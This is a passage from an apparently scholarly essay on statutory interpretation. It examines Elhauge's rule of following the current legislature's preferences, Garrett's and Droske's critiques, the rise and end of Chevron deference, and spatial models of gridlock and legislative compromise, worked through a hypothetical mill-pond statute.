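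When Congress is already amending a statute, correcting an interpretation it dislikes takes less effort, so its failure to do so is stronger evidence than usual that it accepts the interpretation. Even so, one committee might have kept the correction out of the bill. If Congress passes nothing on the subject, that is weaker evidence, and courts generally don't treat it as enough to confirm an interpretation.

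Garrett thinks even *Bob Jones*, where the evidence was unusually rich, doesn't meet his standard. Opponents of the tax agency's policy failed to pass a bill reversing it, but Representatives John Ashbrook and Robert Dornan amended spending bills to limit how the agency could enforce it. The justices disagreed about what those amendments meant. To Garrett, they suggest that opponents could sometimes win when the question came up in the right bill. A judge who looked only at the law on social clubs would have missed that evidence.

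### Agencies as a guide to Congress

Elhauge's main example of the rule in practice was *Chevron* deference, which the Supreme Court established in 1984 and abandoned in 2024. *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* concerned a 1977 law requiring permits for new or modified "stationary sources" of air pollution. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had treated each smokestack as a source. Under President Reagan, it allowed states to treat an entire plant as one source, so a company could install a polluting furnace without a permit if it cut emissions elsewhere in the plant. The Court upheld the change, holding that judges must apply a clear statute but must accept any reasonable reading of an unclear one by the agency in charge.

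An agency's leaders answer to the president and have to worry about congressional committees, so Elhauge considers their decisions a fairly good sign of what could become law. This also explains why *Chevron* allowed an agency to change its interpretation of a statute. A reading first adopted in 1981 would be weak evidence of what Congress meant in 1977, but it could be good evidence of what could become law in 1981.

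Elhauge's account also fits some of the exceptions. On his theory, courts should defer less when officials are less exposed to political pressure. In *United States v. Mead* (2001), the Court refused to give *Chevron* deference to a customs ruling on the tariff for imported day planners. Forty-six customs offices were issuing more than 10,000 such rulings a year, and few politicians could have been following them.

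He thinks agencies should go further than courts. An official deciding what the Lakes Act requires shouldn't wait for official action, because her own decision is the official action. She can consult congressional staff, hearings and the general political mood, which she can judge better than a court can.

Garrett objects that agencies follow the president more than Congress. An agency will choose the reading closest to the president's wishes that Congress won't override. Suppose the president wants to spare the ponds, while both chambers would vote to close them but lack the two-thirds needed to override a veto. The agency can safely spare the ponds, even though Congress would never pass a law sparing them. Garrett calls the result a "current non-overrideable executive branch preference." She applies the same point to *Chevron* itself. The Democrats who controlled the House in 1984 might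 well have refused to enact Reagan's definition of a source, and Reagan could have vetoed the older one, so perhaps neither definition could have become law.

This criticism seems right for periods of divided government. The current-preferences rule would then have required the Court to fall back on the enacting legislature's preferences, while *Chevron* required it to accept the agency's reading. Garrett allows that there may be good reasons to defer to agencies, such as their expertise and accountability to elected officials, but those reasons don't make the judge an agent of Congress.

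She also doubts that *Chevron* influenced the Supreme Court as much as Elhauge's theory requires. She cites William Eskridge and Lauren Baer, who examined more than 1,000 cases from 1984 to 2006 and found that the justices often didn't apply *Chevron* where they could have.

### The cigarette case

In *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), the FDA's new reading of a 1938 law conflicted with later statutes. The 1938 law gave the agency authority over products intended to affect the structure or function of the body. For decades the agency said that this did not include ordinary cigarettes. In 1996, under President Clinton, it concluded that nicotine was a drug and issued rules to keep cigarettes away from children.

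The Court rejected the FDA's reading by five votes to four. Since 1965 Congress had passed six statutes on tobacco, requiring warning labels and restricting advertising but assuming that adults could go on buying cigarettes. The majority thought that if cigarettes came under the 1938 law, the FDA would have to ban them as unsafe, and Congress had plainly decided against a ban.

Elhauge argues that the Court was right not to defer, because the agency's reading conflicted with what Congress was then willing to enact. He says the same of *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006), in which the Court refused to let the Bush administration use federal drug law against doctors who assisted suicides. As Garrett describes his analysis of the cigarette case, the Court then properly turned to the enacting legislature's preferences, since the evidence of current ones was in conflict. That follows the order of his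 steps, but it also shows how much judgment the second step can involve, because the judge had to decide that six statutes about labels and advertising outweighed a formal rule on the question in dispute.

Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco in 2009 but did not let it ban cigarettes altogether. The law illustrates that there were options in 2000 between no regulation and a ban. It does not show what would have passed in 2000, when a different president and Congress were in office.

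### The end of *Chevron*

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), fishing companies challenged a rule that made them pay for government-approved observers on their boats, and the Supreme Court used the case to overrule *Chevron*. The majority relied on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, giving full force to its provision that a court reviewing an agency's action "shall decide all relevant questions of law." In 2002, Elhauge had described *Chevron* as reading that provision narrowly, and had cited this as a precedent for his own proposal to read one-sided interpretive statutes narrowly.

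A deeper problem for Elhauge is the Court's holding that a statute has a single best meaning, fixed when Congress enacts it, and that judges must use every tool of interpretation to find it. If so, a judge always gets an answer at the first of Elhauge's steps, and the default rules never apply. Elhauge could reply that the best available reading may still be more likely wrong than right, even if the Court calls it the statute's meaning.

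After *Loper Bright*, judges may still consider an agency's view, giving it as much weight as its reasoning deserves. The Court said that respect is especially appropriate if the agency adopted the view soon after enactment and kept to it. This reverses the role of agencies in Elhauge's theory, in which a new administration's reading could, under *Chevron*, stand in for the current legislature's preferences. An agency's view is now most useful when it is old, because it helps show what the enacting legislature did.

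Later cases fit this pattern. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Court upheld a rule applying the Gun Control Act of 1968 to some kits for assembling guns. It relied mainly on the text but also treated the agency's long practice of regulating some unfinished gun frames as evidence of what the Act meant. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), it held that trial judges need not follow a 2019 agency ruling that a 1991 law on junk faxes did not cover online fax services. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), it held that a 1977 emergency-powers law did not authorize the president to impose tariffs. One reason the majority gave was that no earlier president had used the law this way.

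Agencies have more freedom when a statute gives them a choice to make. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about the environmental study for a planned railway in Utah, the Court told judges to defer substantially to the agency's decisions about the scope of such a study, because these depend more on facts and policy than on the meaning of words. An enacting legislature can therefore still let later officials keep its law up to date, but only by giving them that power in the statute.

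The Court did not overrule *Rutherford* or *North Haven*, so lawyers can still argue from what Congress did after learning of an interpretation. But that argument seems somewhat weaker after *Loper Bright*. The majority overruled *Chevron* even though, as the dissenters pointed out, Congress had passed or renewed hundreds of statutes while it was in effect and had declined opportunities to abolish it.

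Elhauge separates his claim about what courts do from his claim about what they should do. *Loper Bright* ended judicial deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, which was the largest example supporting the first claim. The decision doesn't refute the second, and Congress could restore deference by amending the 1946 Act. But a judge who wanted to follow current preferences today would have to rely much more on later statutes, which rarely address the question before her.

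### Choosing among three readings

When official action doesn't reveal what the current legislature wants, the judge estimates what the enacting legislature would have done. Elhauge argues that she shouldn't always pick the most likely reading. In his example, a right-wing reading has a 40 percent chance of matching what the legislature would have enacted, a left-wing reading has a 35 percent chance, and a moderate reading has a 25 percent chance, but he would have her choose the moderate one.

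The right-wing reading might let the mill keep its pond as it is, the left-wing reading might require the mill to close it, and the moderate reading might require a lining. Suppose the distance between two readings measures how much a legislature that wanted one result would dislike the other, and that the two extremes are 2 units apart, with the moderate reading 1 unit from each. The table multiplies the chance of each mistake by its size and compares the result with a case in which every mistake has size 1.

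| Reading the court chooses | Expected loss if distance matters | Expected loss if every mistake costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right-wing (40 percent) | 0.35 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Moderate (25 percent) | 0.40 × 1 + 0.35 × 1 = 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Left-wing (35 percent) | 0.40 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.05 | 0.65 |

If distance matters, the moderate reading has the lowest expected loss, even though it is the least likely to be exactly right. Elhauge proves that this holds wherever the moderate reading lies between the extremes, as long as each extreme has less than a 50 percent chance of being correct. Let *p* be the chance that the right-wing reading is correct, and *D* its distance from the moderate one. If the court moves from the right-wing reading to the moderate one, its loss rises by *D* with probability *p* and otherwise falls by *D*, because the court ends up closer to what the legislature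 wanted. The expected change in loss is *pD* − (1 − *p*)*D*, or (2*p* − 1)*D*, which is negative whenever *p* is below one half.

If every mistake is equally bad, the court should choose the right-wing reading, because it is the most likely to be correct. On these odds, the moderate reading is better only if a half measure disappoints the legislature less than 70 percent as much as a complete defeat. That assumption may be reasonable for many disputes about money or deadlines. But if the lining cost so much that the mill had to shut down, a Congress that wanted to save the jobs would dislike requiring it about as much as a ban.

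Garrett finds the proof persuasive but somewhat unrealistic, since judges can't assign such exact probabilities and may disagree about which reading is moderate. Elhauge doesn't expect them to do the arithmetic and proposes a rule of thumb that favors the middle ground when several readings are plausible. He thinks courts with several judges already tend that way because someone has to assemble a majority. But under *Loper Bright*, a judge must find the single best reading, so she has no reason to choose one she considers less likely than another just because it is safer.

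### Provoking an answer

Under a *preference-eliciting default rule*, a judge who can't estimate either legislature's preferences with much confidence may choose a reading that she thinks is less likely to match them, because Congress is more likely to correct that reading if it is wrong.

Suppose the judge is 65 percent confident that Congress would spare the pond. If she spares it and is wrong, there is an 80 percent chance that the mistake will last, since the swimmers have no lobbyists. If she closes it and is wrong, the chance is 20 percent, since the paper industry can get a hearing in Congress. Sparing the pond therefore has a 28 percent chance of leaving a lasting mistake (0.35 × 0.80), and closing it has a 13 percent chance (0.65 × 0.20). She should close it, if Congress can correct her before her decision does any harm.

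Harm done before Congress corrects the ruling can change the answer. Given these chances that a mistake will last, Elhauge calculates that provoking Congress makes sense whenever the judge is less than 80 percent confident in her best estimate. If half the damage occurs before Congress acts, the threshold falls to 60 percent, so a judge who is 65 percent confident should now spare the pond. The harm in this case could be considerable, because a mill that closes for two years may never reopen.

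Elhauge sets three conditions: the legislature's preferences must be uncertain, the legislature must be substantially more likely to correct one reading than the other, and the harm in the meantime must be acceptable. If tourism companies were as well organized as the paper industry, the second condition would fail, and the judge should make her best estimate of what the legislature prefers.

He uses this theory to explain the *rule of lenity*, under which courts read unclear criminal laws in favor of the defendant. People accused of street crimes have little influence in Congress, but prosecutors have a lot and can ask for a new law if a court wrongly favors the defendant. He explains *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006) in a similar way. The Supreme Court ruled for a Guantanamo Bay detainee in a dispute over how the government could try him, and Congress responded with a statute the same year. Expecting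 to have to respond like this also gives legislators a reason to write more clearly in the first place.

Garrett accepts that lenity fits the theory fairly well, but thinks Elhauge includes too many other canons. Courts often use rules about the wording of lists, for instance, and usually say they are trying to find out what the enactors meant. She also questions one of his best examples. In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), the Court stopped a nearly finished dam to protect the snail darter, a small fish, and Congress then created a procedure for exempting some projects from the Endangered Species Act. Elhauge would hope for this outcome, but the majority and dissenting opinions had both openly called for Congress to act, so we can't tell whether the Court's choice of reading contributed to it.

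In *Brown & Williamson*, by contrast, Garrett thinks the Court could have upheld the FDA's rules to provoke Congress into legislating. It was uncertain what the Congress of 1938 would have wanted once people knew how dangerous cigarettes were. The tobacco industry had enough influence to seek a new law, and the rules on advertising and sales to children wouldn't have ruined it in the meantime. Her argument is plausible, but the industry might have had to wait, because Clinton, whose administration wrote the rules, could have vetoed any bill to reverse them until he left office in January 2001.

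If the judge can neither estimate what Congress wants nor prompt Congress to answer, Elhauge would have her follow state law where the states have a clear preference, and otherwise choose the reading that fits best with the common law and avoids constitutional doubts. In the mill's case, she might apply the state's ordinary rules on pollution that crosses property lines. This approach makes different judges more likely to reach the same result, but it doesn't make them more likely to guess what Congress wants. Garrett finds this the least convincing part of the theory, because it assumes a controversial view of how much authority the states should have.

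### Is there a preference to find?

Garrett argues that Elhauge's "preferences" are the same thing as legislative intent. Many scholars had given up on intent because a legislature has hundreds of members with different reasons for voting. She thinks he brings intent back, first for the enacting legislature and then for the current one.

The criticism is largely fair for the enacting legislature. Elhauge's judge reads the same debates an intentionalist would and asks a closely related question, but he claims less about the answer. He assumes only that some rules were more likely to pass than others, not that members shared a thought about seepage. "Intent" fits the current legislature much less well. Today's Congress didn't pass the Lakes Act and may have no intention about it at all, so a judge who estimates its preference is predicting how it would vote.

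Garrett's more serious objection to that forecast is that Congress rarely votes on one policy at a time. A ban on seepage might fail alone but pass as part of a large spending bill, and a law protecting the ponds might pass in a different bill the same year. Whether a policy passes depends on which committees handle the bill, what party leaders add to it, and whether senators can delay it. Garrett mentions that both candidates in the 2008 presidential election had voted against bills to fund American troops in Iraq because of other provisions in those bills. Someone who considered only the funding would have predicted their votes wrongly. She concludes that several conflicting preferences may be enactable at once, and that judges can choose the one they like.

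Garrett thinks the enacting legislature is easier to study because its statute took one path through Congress, which people can reconstruct. This is a real advantage if the record shows what members agreed about ponds. The advantage is much smaller if nobody mentioned ponds, because the judge then has to imagine how the Congress of 1970 would have packaged a provision it never considered. Much of her objection therefore also applies to the enactor-preferences rule.

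Elhauge would restrict the evidence. His judge follows an agency's rule or a later statute and otherwise moves on to the next step, so she doesn't have to reconstruct party strategy or hear testimony from political scientists. Garrett doubts that judges would stay within those limits, because they could often call an unclear statute old or obscure enough to justify the looser estimates that Elhauge allows. Elhauge's answer was also more convincing when *Chevron* gave judges a simple rule for many cases. Without it, the judge in the mill's case might have to decide whether a law about drinking wells shows what Congress would do about a pond beside a lake.

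## What if the current legislature is divided?

A judge might know exactly what each member of today's Congress wants and still not find a single congressional preference about the mill's pond. Under Elhauge's rule, she has to predict what would become law if Congress took up the question. When the House, the Senate and the president disagree, that outcome depends on where they start and who writes the bill.

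### Three actors on one scale

In this example, a scale from 0 to 100 measures how strictly the Lakes Act treats seepage. At 0 every pond stays as it is, and at 100 every pond must close immediately. The House's ideal is 40, the Senate's is 55 and the president's is 70, and each prefers whichever of two rules is closer to its ideal. All three must agree to any new statute. For simplicity, the example ignores filibusters and veto overrides.

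A law at 50 will stay there, because the House would reject anything stricter and the president would veto anything more lenient. The same is true of every point from 40 to 70, a range known as the *gridlock interval*. For any proposed change to a policy in this range, at least one actor with a veto would rather keep the existing policy.

If the law stands at 20, all three actors want a stricter rule, so they will go at least as far as 40. The House would accept anything up to 60, which is as far above its ideal of 40 as 20 is below it, so bargaining ends between 40 and 60. If the law stands at 90, all three want a more lenient rule, but the president will accept nothing below 50, so bargaining ends between 50 and 70.

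The next table shows where the law ends up if one actor drafts a bill and the others can only take it or leave it. They take it if it leaves them no worse off. (The president would need an ally in Congress to introduce the bill.)

| Where the law starts | House drafts | Senate drafts | President drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 55 | 60 |
| 30 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 80 | 60 | 60 | 70 |
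| 90 | 50 | 55 | 70 |

This creates a circular problem for a judge who wants to follow the current legislature. She consults Congress's preference to choose a reading, but that preference depends partly on the reading she would have chosen without it. Congress's response would fall between 40 and 50 if she would otherwise read the Act at 30, but between 60 and 70 if she would otherwise read it at 80. Because the Act is unclear, the law has no agreed starting point until a court supplies one. She could start from existing practice, which has let the mill use its pond for decades, but that favors whoever already benefits from it.

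Elhauge handles possible deadlock by setting it aside and rescaling the odds of the readings that might pass. If there is a 50 percent chance that nothing passes, and three readings have chances of 20, 15 and 15 percent, he treats their relative odds as 40, 30 and 30 percent. This is sensible when a judge is unsure what Congress would do. But if the law already stands between 40 and 70, no alternative can pass, so there are no odds to rescale.

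Elhauge intends his theory to work in other political systems, including parliamentary ones. If a single party controls both the government and the only chamber that matters, the interval may shrink almost to a point, making the current legislature's preference much easier to identify. In the US Congress, the filibuster can widen the interval by giving an effective veto to a minority of senators whose views lie outside it. Congress's power to override vetoes can narrow the interval by weakening the president.

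### Silence from a divided Congress

Congress would leave a reading of either 42 or 68 in place, so a later judge can infer from its silence only that the reading probably lies somewhere in the gridlock interval. Even that inference assumes that passing a law takes no effort.

Schwartz, Spiller and Urbiztondo (1994), in *A Positive Theory of Legislative Intent*, include the cost of passing an override. They simplify Congress to one chamber with a pivotal member, whose support decides whether a bill passes. If she prefers policy *P* and the court chooses *x*, her loss is *a*|*x* − *P*|, where *a* measures how much she cares about the subject. She will seek an override only if her loss is larger than that cost. Suppose *P* is 50 and the cost is 20. If *a* is 2, she tolerates any reading from 40 to 60. If *a* is 0.5, she tolerates any from 10 to 90. A reading can therefore survive because Congress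 is divided or because it doesn't care enough about the subject to override the court.

*Griffin v. Oceanic Contractors* (1982) shows how hard it is to tell why Congress left a court's reading of a statute in place. An employer had withheld $412.50 from a welder. A federal statute set a penalty of two days' pay for each day that payment was late, and the trial judge awarded $6,881.60 by counting only the days until the welder found another job. The Supreme Court applied the statute literally and raised the penalty to $302,790.40. In *Post-Enactment Legislative Signals*, Eskridge (1994) reports no noticeable effort to override the decision and explains that Congress rarely overrides labor relations decisions because the subject is so contentious. But a 1983 House committee report endorsed the literal reading, so some members may have approved of it.

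Schwartz and colleagues suggest that courts can learn more from legislative history than from silence. Detailed committee reports and long debates take effort, so they signal that Congress cares about a subject and might act on it. Eskridge thinks a version of this theory explains the decisions of the Burger Court, which sat from 1969 to 1986, but not those of its successor.

In *United States v. Board of Commissioners of Sheffield* (1978), the Supreme Court held that part of the Voting Rights Act of 1965 applied to cities. The dissenters had a strong argument from the text and from what Congress expected in 1965, but by 1975 even the Act's critics assumed that it covered cities. Congress's views were less clear in the snail darter case, decided the same year as *Sheffield*. The sponsors of the Endangered Species Act wanted broad protection, while the committees in charge of spending later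 said that work on the dam at issue could continue. The Court followed the statute's broad wording. Eskridge takes the contrast between the two cases as evidence that judges return to ordinary legal considerations when later Congresses give mixed signals.

*Flood v. Kuhn* (1972) is more doubtful. The Court had exempted professional baseball from antitrust law fifty years earlier, and it now kept the exemption, pointing to Congress's repeated failure to end it. Members had introduced dozens of bills on sports and antitrust between 1957 and 1965, and nearly all would have extended baseball's exemption to other sports. One passed the House in 1958 and another passed the Senate in 1965, so the exemption had support in each chamber. But neither became law, so Congress might also have been unable to restore the exemption if the Court had abolished it.

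### Voting cycles and control of the agenda

So far, we have treated each chamber as one person with a single ideal point. This is a fair simplification when every member prefers rules closer to her own place on the scale, because the middle member's preferred rule would then beat any other in a majority vote. But sometimes members' preferences don't fit on a scale.

Suppose the House consists of three equal groups. The first would most like to leave the ponds alone, then to require linings, then to close the ponds. The second prefers linings, then closure, then leaving the ponds alone. The third wants closure, but it would rather leave the ponds alone than line them, because it thinks linings would waste money and make the ponds look safe. Two of the three groups therefore prefer leaving the ponds alone to lining them, two prefer lining them to closing them, and two prefer closing them to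 leaving them alone, so whatever the House chooses, a majority would prefer something else.

The result then depends on the order of the votes. If the House first compares leaving the ponds alone with lining them, leaving them alone wins but then loses to closure. If the House first compares lining with closure, lining wins but then loses to leaving the ponds alone. A chair who controls the agenda can decide what happens to the mill without changing anyone's mind, as long as members vote sincerely.

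The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this kind of problem extends beyond majority rule. *Public Choice Defended* explains that no way of combining preferences can guarantee a few basic qualities that most people would want from it. The judge Frank Easterbrook, quoted by Schwartz and colleagues, drew a strong conclusion from this research. Because someone controls the agenda, he argued, a court could know every legislator's full list of preferences and still be unable to say what the legislature would have done with a proposal it never considered.

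Schwartz and colleagues reply that agenda control makes the outcome easier to predict. If one committee decides what reaches the floor, a judge only has to work out what that committee would do. In the example on the scale, a judge who knew that the law started at 20 and that the House would draft the bill could predict 40 exactly. McNollgast's *Legislative Intent* also uses the structure of the legislative process to answer the claim that majority rule is chaotic.

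Under this reply, the judge can still make a prediction but has less reason to follow it. In the House with three groups, the judge would be predicting what the chair wants, and most members would prefer another result. Elhauge accepts the influence of committees as part of the process a society has chosen. But a person who favors the current legislature because it represents voters better than the enacting one has less reason to accept the chair's choice, especially when the chair never had to make it in public.

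Legislators can also change how the process works. *Norm-Breakers, Rights-Makers* (Elinson 2024) presents historical evidence that breaking congressional norms was critical to passing the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965. A judge in 1963 who assumed that Congress would keep following its norms might have concluded that no strong civil rights law could pass.

Elhauge's approach needs only better-than-random estimates of what could pass, and these are possible even when members disagree. But a voting cycle undermines his advice to choose the moderate reading in doubtful cases. His proof assumes that the readings fall on a single scale, so that the middle one partly satisfies everyone, whereas the lining is the worst result for the third group in the House.

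### Does a real vote give the enactors an advantage?

The enacting legislature also had committees, chairs and possible voting cycles. Suppose that in 1970 the House most preferred 10, the Senate 25 and the president 35. Without the Act there would have been no limit on seepage, so the law started at 0. The House would have accepted anything up to 20. A provision on seepage would have been set at 10 if the House had drafted it and at 20 if the Senate had. So the question of what the Congress of 1970 would have enacted also has more than one possible answer.

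A judge interpreting an unclear statute has a definite starting point, because she knows what the law was before the statute passed. She can also study how the bill got through Congress, including whose votes it needed.

Knowing whose votes the bill needed also helps a judge decide which speeches to believe. Rodriguez and Weingast (2003), in *The Positive Political Theory of Legislative History*, observe that a bill's ardent supporters usually describe it broadly, while moderates stress the limits they secured. A judge who relies on the supporters may enforce a version of the bill that could not have passed. They recommend that she look at the changes that won over the pivotal legislators. Elhauge agrees that a court should follow these legislators when it can tell what they would have accepted.

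The vote on the Lakes Act ended any cycle over its wording, but the legislature did not vote on ponds. Easterbrook doubts that legislatures have intentions beyond what they enact, and in *Judges as honest agents* (2010) he argues that judges should faithfully carry out the enacting legislature's statutes. These views are consistent, because a judge can be loyal to a text without knowing what the legislature would have added to it. To apply the enactor-preferences default rule, however, she must estimate what it would have added, so she needs evidence about the bargaining of 1970 as well as the fact that the Act passed.

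### A reading designed to survive

Suppose the evidence shows that the enactors would have chosen 20. A judge who follows them reads the Act at 20, even though today's House, Senate and president all prefer a stricter rule. If they act, the law will end up between 40 and 60. Ferejohn and Weingast's strategic faithful agent, who serves the enactors but anticipates an override, reads the Act at 40, the closest reading to 20 that no new statute can displace.

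The strategic reading doesn't always help the enactors. If the House would draft the override, the law would end at 40 anyway, so a judge who chooses 40 herself gains nothing and gives up the chance that Congress will never act. If the president's allies would draft it, the law would end at 60, 40 points from what the enactors wanted. Reading the Act at 20 would then leave the law 40 points away if Congress overrides and exactly where the enactors wanted it otherwise, while reading it at 40 would leave it 20 points away for certain. The strategic reading is therefore better on average only if an override is more than 50 percent likely. Elhauge puts the overall chance that Congress overrides a statutory decision at 6 to 8 percent. The chance should be higher for a reading that everyone in power dislikes, but it would have to be much higher to justify the strategy.

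Elhauge's main objection to Ferejohn and Weingast's model, and to others like it, is that it ignores the older statutes still in force when a legislature sits. Suppose courts in 1970 were interpreting a 1930 river pollution law whose enactors wanted 0. With the House at 10 and the president at 35, a strategic agent of those enactors would have read the law at 10. The Congress of 1970 might have preferred 20, and Elhauge's rule could have produced that result if official action revealed the preference. He concludes that a legislature might want judges to be its own strategic agents, but would not want them to be strategic agents of every earlier legislature.

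He also questions why a society would want courts to avoid provoking Congress, when Congress's response might reveal what it wants. And he notes that models of this kind assume judges know everyone's preferences perfectly. That assumption matters because the mistakes that last are the ones that move the law too far from what the enactors wanted. If the strategic judge wrongly thinks the House is at 50, she reads the Act at 50, and nobody can correct her, since 50 lies inside the interval. If she wrongly thinks the House is at 30, she reads the Act at 30, and all three actors have a reason to replace her reading.

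### Following the last coalition that could legislate

When the current legislature is deadlocked, Elhauge would have judges follow the most recent preferences that were strong enough to enact a law. He wants to keep judges from choosing a side and so expanding their own influence. He also thinks taking sides would undermine the Constitution, which lets the House, the Senate and the president each insist that new laws serve their own constituents.

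The judge may then have to follow a third legislature. Suppose a 2010 law on seepage into drinking wells suggests that the Congress of that year preferred about 60 for the ponds. She would then read the Lakes Act at 60, although the Congress of 1970 wanted 20 and today's House wants 40. If Congress has passed no relevant statute since 1970, the Lakes Act itself is the most recent indication of what Congress prefers, and she would follow the Congress that enacted it.

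Elhauge says elsewhere that a legislature, in his theory, lasts as long as its political coalition. One could therefore argue that the coalition of 2010 remains in charge until another can replace its laws. This is a reasonable account of which policies stay in force, but it poorly describes what people now in office want, and accepting it would sacrifice much of the current-preferences rule's advantage in keeping law responsive to present voters.

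The 2010 law at least has the authority of an actual vote. Ross, in *Against Constitutional Mainstreaming*, criticizes the Supreme Court for often interpreting statutes to reflect the values in its own recent constitutional decisions rather than those in more recent statutes. Giving priority to later statutes limits this tendency, whether or not the legislature that passed them is still in power.

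Elhauge's answer works better when the actors disagree about which way to change the law than when they disagree only about how far to go. If an old reading stands at 50, the House wants to relax it and the president wants to tighten it, so keeping it avoids taking sides. If the old reading stands at 20, all three want to tighten it. Returning to 20 because they can't agree how far to go gives them a rule they all like less than 40. The strategic agent's reading then looks attractive because it moves the law only as far as everyone now in power would support. But the judge would need good official evidence that all three wanted at least 40, and a divided Congress is unlikely to supply it.

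The rule for deadlocks also changes the trade that Elhauge offers each legislature. A divided Congress gives up later influence over its own statutes but gets little influence over older ones in return, because courts follow an earlier coalition's preferences. A united Congress gets more than the basic argument suggests, because its preferences continue to govern unclear statutes during later deadlocks. A Congress that expected to be divided for most of its term would find the trade less attractive.

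### Will moderates still compromise?

How courts resolve unclear statutes may also affect whether legislators can pass new ones. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 is Rodriguez and Weingast's leading example of a statute that depended on compromise. Ending a Senate filibuster then took sixty-seven votes. Twenty of the sixty-seven Democratic senators were southerners who strongly opposed the bill, so its supporters needed at least twenty of the thirty-three Republicans. According to Rodriguez and Weingast, the median Republican was more conservative than every northern Democrat, so the bill needed conservative votes, and its supporters had to accept amendments to get them.

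In *The Paradox of Expansionist Statutory Interpretations* (2007), Rodriguez and Weingast argue that courts later undid many bargains of this kind. According to Droske's description of their account, these include the bargain at issue in *Weber*, the case about Kaiser's training program. Moderates learned that a limit they had won in Congress might not last in court, and became less willing to support ambitious bills. Rodriguez and Weingast blame this reluctance for much of the shortage of progressive social legislation after the early 1970s and for part of the growing polarization in Congress. The blog post *Treaty-Making and Adjudication* (2006), which reproduces the paper's abstract, suggests that trade agreements may work similarly, and that diplomats may reach new ones more easily if judges stay close to the text.

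Suppose existing law stands at 10 on the scale, a bill would move it to 45, and a moderate senator whose vote the bill needs would most like 30. The bill is 15 points from her ideal and existing law is 20 points away, so she votes for it. If she expects courts to stretch the new law to 55, which is 25 points from her ideal, she votes against it. She can have reason to oppose the bill even if she thinks stretching is unlikely. If there is a chance *q* that courts will move the law to 70, which is 40 points from her ideal, her expected loss from supporting the bill is 15(1 − *q*) + 40*q*, or 15 + 25*q*. This exceeds her loss of 20 under existing law whenever *q* is above one in five.

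If she belongs to the minority party, her change of mind also makes the vote look more partisan. The supporters have lost a law they could have had because they tried to win more in court. Some supporters might still prefer that strategy, since a broad reading of an existing statute is a more certain gain than a bill that might have failed anyway.

Moderates have a clear reason to worry in the model, but that doesn't show that court decisions caused the decline in legislation. Republicans were gradually replacing conservative southern Democrats over the same decades, which would have polarized the parties whatever courts did. Congress also passed the Americans with Disabilities Act in 1990 and a major civil rights act in 1991, years after the decisions that were supposed to have deterred moderates.

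Slocum (2008), in *The Problematic Nature of Contractionist Statutory Interpretations*, accepts much of the argument about the 1960s and 1970s but says that courts have since come to rely on rules that usually narrow a statute's meaning. He thinks narrow readings may not discourage moderates but are still inconsistent with faithful agency. In the example, if courts shrink the new law from 45 to 25, the moderate is happier, and an ardent supporter who wants 80 still prefers 25 to 10. But if courts have been reading statutes narrowly for some time, fear that they will expand statutes can't easily explain why Congress remained so polarized.

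### Does the same worry apply to Elhauge's rule?

Droske thinks it does, even though a court applying the rule would move the law only after the legislature had moved, and the legislature could move in either direction. Suppose the senator expects a later Congress to pull the reading up or down 15 points from 45, with equal probability. The law will end at 30, her ideal, or at 60, 30 points away from it. Her average loss is still 15, so she votes for the bill. If she expects swings of 25 points, the law will end at 20 or 70, her average loss rises to 25, and she votes against it. Removing the bias toward expansion helps her only if she doesn't expect large changes in political preferences.

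Elhauge could answer that a legislator gains influence over older statutes in return. But she gets that influence whether or not this bill passes, so it gives her no reason to vote for the bill. A legislature might therefore be right to prefer Elhauge's rule overall and still find some compromises harder to reach because of it.

A better answer is that a legislator can demand clear wording, which courts applying Elhauge's rule aren't allowed to update. Droske replies that Elhauge doesn't define when a statute is unclear, so judges can often invoke the default rule when it suits them. He cites a 1998 study by Frank Cross and Emerson Tiller, which found that judges used the *Chevron* doctrine selectively to get results they favored. *Chevron* also applied only to unclear statutes, so the study is relevant evidence that a judge's politics can affect whether she follows a rule meant to restrain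 her. Clear wording still makes such evasion harder, though it can't prevent it.

Droske's other concern is that official action may be poor evidence of what moderates prefer. An agency has no particular reason to ask whether its position could get past a filibuster. This objection was serious when courts deferred to agencies under *Chevron*, but it matters less after *Loper Bright*. Later statutes are better evidence, apart from provisions that moderates accepted only as part of a larger bill. Droske wants Elhauge to restrict what counts as official action.

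Droske also uses Rodriguez and Weingast's argument to challenge Elhauge's claim that Congress will probably override unwelcome readings on subjects that arouse strong feelings. Strong feelings on both sides can just as easily keep a reading in place. If the House strongly wants 40 and the president strongly wants 70, each will block the other's attempt to change a court's reading of 50. On such subjects, the court's choice may matter most when the current legislature gives it the least guidance.

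## Do courts in fact follow the current legislature?

Supreme Court decisions have sometimes moved with the politics of the sitting Congress. That pattern, which defenders of the current-preferences rule would welcome, has several possible explanations. A justice may track Congress because she thinks the law requires it, or because she expects Congress to undo decisions it dislikes. The justices may also ignore Congress altogether, and the Court may shift only because the voters who elected a new Congress also elected the president who appointed the newest justices.

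### Four kinds of judge

On the scale used earlier for the Lakes Act, the House most prefers 40, the Senate 55 and the president 70, while the Congress of 1970 wanted 20. Suppose the Senate would draft any new bill, so 55 could now pass, and an agency rule shows this. An election then makes all three ten points stricter. The gridlock interval moves from 40–70 to 50–80, and a new agency rule shows that 65 could pass. The table gives the reading each kind of judge would choose before and after the election, for a Court whose ideal is 10 and for one whose ideal is 60.

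| What the judge follows | Court's ideal is 10 | Court's ideal is 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Her own views | 10, then 10 | 60, then 60 |
| Her own views, as far as Congress will let them stand | 40, then 50 | 60, then 60 |
| The enacting legislature | 20, then 20 | 20, then 20 |
| The current legislature, as a legal rule | 55, then 65 | 55, then 65 |

Researchers can rarely place a decision exactly on such a scale, and can usually see only whether decisions became stricter when Congress did. If the Court's ideal is 10, this happens whether justices are avoiding an override or following the current legislature as a rule, so researchers can't use the data to tell the two apart. Strategic agents of the enactors, like those in Ferejohn and Weingast's model, would also move from 40 to 50.

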